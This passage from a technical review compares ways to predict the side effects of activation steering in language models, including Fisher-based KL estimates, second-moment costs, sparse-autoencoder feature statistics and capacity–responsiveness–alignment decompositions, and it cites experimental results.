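C describes where activations usually lie, and G describes how the output responds when they change. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is usually large but later layers barely respond to it, while the second is usually small but later layers amplify it. Let C be diagonal with values 4 and 0.25, and let G be diagonal with values 0.1 and 4. The concept depends equally on both entries, and the developer wants to raise their sum by 0.2.

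| Method | Change v | Second-moment cost | Estimated KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal push | (0.100, 0.100) | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| Lowest second-moment cost | (0.012, 0.188) | 0.009 | 0.071 |
| Lowest estimated KL | (0.195, 0.005) | 0.152 | 0.002 |

Minimising the second-moment penalty puts nearly all of the change into the sensitive entry, which makes the estimated KL about 3.5 times that of an equal push and 36 times the minimum. C also includes the mean activation, so the penalty is high for a direction with a large constant value, even if that direction carries no information about the text.

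In real models the two matrices probably agree more than this. Shafran and Geva found that steering vectors built from differences in mean activations had 90% more capacity than random vectors of the same length, where capacity is √(vᵀGv). Directions in which activations differ between texts therefore tend to affect the output more than random ones. C may also have an advantage over a G computed for one prediction, because it can penalise changes to features that matter only later in the text.

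### Scoring sparse-autoencoder features

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it contributes to the activation. Developers can steer a model with a feature by adding its decoder vector to the residual stream.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether simple statistics can identify features that steer cleanly. The experiments used 300 features from each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each decoder vector at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, with a strength of 1, and calculated two scores:

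- **Stability** is the average cosine between the logit change in each passage and the mean logit change. It is close to 1 if the feature has the same effect everywhere. One version keeps the sign of each cosine and another drops it.
- **Collateral** is the number of features at a later layer whose values change by more than 0.05, divided by the average length of the logit change. The count covers a fixed panel of frequently active features.

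The predictors fall into several families. The geometric predictors are the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and "crowding", the similarity between a decoder vector and its nearest neighbours. Direct-logit statistics describe the logit change that would result if the decoder vector were passed directly to the unembedding. Co-activation statistics describe which other features are active at the same time. Duan also used how often and how strongly the feature itself is active.

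Duan combined these statistics in a linear regression and tested it on features left out of the fit. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured scores. "Features moved" is the collateral count before dividing by the logit change, and "combined" leaves out activation strength.

| Model and score | Frequency | Activation strength | Geometry | Direct logits | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
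| GPT-2 Small, signed stability | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, features moved | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M, signed stability | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-70M, features moved | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B, signed stability | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B, features moved | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
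| Llama-3.1-8B, signed stability | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, features moved | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The combined predictors worked moderately well, but the useful ones differed between models. Crowding was the best single predictor on GPT-2 Small, while the size of the direct-logit change was the best predictor of features moved on Pythia and Llama. A developer would therefore have to refit the regression for each new model by steering with a few hundred features and measuring the results.

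Part of the apparent success on Llama comes from differences in the length of the decoder vectors, which varies in Llama's autoencoder but not in the other three. An intervention of strength 1 therefore changes the activations more for some features than for others. When Duan divided the number of moved features by the size of the logit change, the correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.47.

### Choosing features in advance

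Duan then used the regression to rank new features, and compared the best-ranked features with the worst-ranked ones on new passages. On GPT-2 Small, the best-ranked features had a stability of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the worst-ranked, and caused 13% less collateral damage. On Llama, they caused 26% less collateral damage, but stability was about the same. On Pythia, only stability was clearly better.

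On Gemma, the features predicted to be clean had 4% less collateral than those predicted to be messy, but about as much as features chosen at random (0.433 against 0.434). The ranking therefore helped avoid the worst Gemma features but did not find better-than-average ones. The Llama result also depended on the autoencoder, since with a dictionary four times as large, the reduction in collateral was 16% and no longer statistically significant.

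Duan varied the intervention strength only on GPT-2 Small. The advantage in stability held at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, but the advantage in collateral damage was no longer significant at 2. Some weakening at higher strengths is unsurprising, because Duan motivates the predictors with a first-order expansion.

All of these interventions changed the models' outputs very little. At a strength of 1, the average KL divergence in the screening test was about 0.007 nats on Pythia, 0.001 on Gemma and less than 0.0005 on GPT-2 Small. Doubling the strength on GPT-2 would raise the average to roughly 0.002 nats at most, far below the 0.1 nats in Luo and colleagues' audit of steering vectors. The prediction of collateral damage therefore weakened at a strength many developers would consider too low to be useful.

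The direct-logit statistic is a simplified form of the Fisher estimate. Replacing the Jacobian with the unembedding matrix U and giving every token equal weight turns vᵀGv into ‖Uv‖², the squared size of the direct-logit change. The statistic leaves out the later layers and the model's current probabilities. It still predicts side effects fairly well on two models, so the full estimate might do better, particularly at strengths this low. Duan measured the KL divergence for each feature but did not include a Fisher predictor.

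### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva use Fisher information directly, but combine it with two other quantities to predict a specific effect. Let r be a vector with a 1 for each token that expresses a concept and a 0 for every other token. The probability of the concept is then rᵀp, and a small change v moves it by approximately rᵀFJv. This expression is the covariance between r and the logit change Jv under the model's probabilities, so it splits into three factors:

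change in probability ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is the standard deviation of the logit change, or the square root of twice the estimated KL.
- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), depends only on the concept's current probability P and equals √(P(1 − P)). It is highest when P is one half.
- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv), is the correlation between the concept's tokens and the logit changes. It is negative if the intervention suppresses the concept.

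Suppose capacity is 0.2 and alignment is 0.5. If the concept starts at a probability of 10%, its responsiveness is 0.3 and the intervention raises its probability by about 3 percentage points. If the concept starts at 0.1%, the increase is only 0.3 points, although the estimated KL is 0.02 nats in both cases.

In these terms, the steering audits held capacity roughly fixed by matching KL, while alignment could still differ between directions.

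Shafran and Geva tested what each factor adds by intervening on 16,000 passages of web text with directions for 50 concepts. They labelled a factor "high" in the top quarter of cases and "low" in the bottom quarter, then measured how much each intervention promoted its concept. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it.

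These results confirm that the predicted signs and rough sizes hold at the tested strength. They are weaker evidence that the three factors are separate mechanisms, because the first-order prediction is the product of all three. A small factor therefore makes the prediction small, and a negative correlation makes it negative.

Capacity alone can wrongly predict where an intervention will have the most effect. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva added a direction for "green" at different positions. Capacity was highest at the final position, but alignment was only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The first-order effect on the final prediction was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the final position.

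Alignment also varies with the text. For most models, the locally best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction from another context kept at most 40% of the local direction's alignment. Duan's stability scores of about 0.2 on Gemma and Llama fit this pattern. A predictor that assigns one fixed score to a feature or vector can't capture this variation.

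### From concept promotion to lost capability

Shafran and Geva measured concept promotion, not collateral damage, but the same formula applies to the tokens of a correct benchmark answer. To first order, an intervention with a capacity of 0.2 can lower the probability of the correct answer by at most about 10 percentage points if that probability starts at 50%, and by about 2 points if it starts at 99%. Capacity therefore limits the first-order damage, responsiveness identifies the questions most at risk, and alignment determines whether the change helps or hurts. Calculating the last two requires knowing the correct answers, so the Fisher estimate loses one of its main advantages, which is not needing them. No benchmark experiment tests this use of the three factors.

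High capacity can also be desirable, because steering along a direction with very low capacity does little damage but may also have little of the effect the developer wants. Shafran and Geva averaged G over contexts and trained linear probes using only its 128 most sensitive directions. On a measure that combines concept expression and fluency, steering with these probes scored 17% to 118% higher than steering with ordinary probes, depending on the model. FishBack favours less sensitive directions, but the two results are compatible because FishBack holds the concept change fixed, while the probe experiment chooses the best strength for each vector.

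The finding about responsiveness is relevant to one weakness of the quadratic estimate, which is that it can miss rare tokens that may become plausible. As long as the text remained fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability gained through steering went to tokens already in the top 2.5% of the vocabulary. This is only partly reassuring, because 2.5% of Gemma-2's vocabulary is about 6,400 tokens, most of which are very unlikely in any given context.

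### Predicting which behaviours will change

A developer may want to know which behaviours an intervention strengthens or weakens, as well as how much it changes the model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* addresses this with its matrix of side effects, measured on two Gemma models and one Qwen model with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

Cosine similarity between steering vectors, and variants of it, explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. This is partly because similarity is symmetric, while the effect of steering one behaviour on another can differ from the effect in reverse. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. A Fisher-weighted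 similarity, vᵀGw for two vectors v and w, would not solve this, because it is also symmetric.

The paper instead uses unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer affects activations four or five layers later, then applies a linear probe for each behaviour to the result. In 68% to 78% of flagged cases, this method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The quadratic estimate can't make this prediction because it is the same for v and −v.

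### Comparing the predictors

| Predictor | Requirements | Tested against |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic estimate, or capacity | Derivatives through the later layers in each context | Measured KL divergence |
| Second-moment cost | Activations from ordinary text | Benchmark accuracy as strength varies |
| Feature statistics | A sparse autoencoder and measured side effects for some features | Stability and changes in later features |
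| Propagated steering vectors | Unsteered text and a probe for each behaviour | Direction of changes in judged behaviour |

The second-moment cost is the simplest to compute because it needs no gradients. COAST, which uses it, generated text only 0.9% to 4.0% more slowly than the unsteered models. However, the second-moment cost requires a large matrix at each intervention point, and the matrices for the 64 points COAST uses in Llama-3.1-8B contain about a billion numbers in total. The quadratic estimate for a single vector needs no stored matrix or training data, but a developer must repeat the calculation in every context. Once the regression is fitted, feature statistics take little computation for each new feature.

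The evidence is hard to compare because each study predicts a different outcome. Nguyen and colleagues have the most direct evidence on benchmarks, but their test mostly compares weak with strong steering. Shafran and Geva's evidence for capacity covers a wide range of strengths, but they measure side effects only by KL divergence. Neither Duan's paper nor the forecasting paper links its predictions to benchmark losses.

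None of the studies covered here tests Fisher and non-Fisher predictors of capability loss on the same interventions. FishBack comes closest. Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods, including one that uses the covariance of activations, and they attribute its gains to the Fisher metric. But their experiment compares steering methods by KL divergence, not predictors of capability loss.

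A direct test would calculate the quadratic estimate, the second-moment cost and the vector length for the same interventions, matched on their intended effect, and compare how well each measure ranks the interventions by benchmark loss. Length is a strong baseline because relative vector length alone tracked the damage fairly well in Raj's experiments with CAA.
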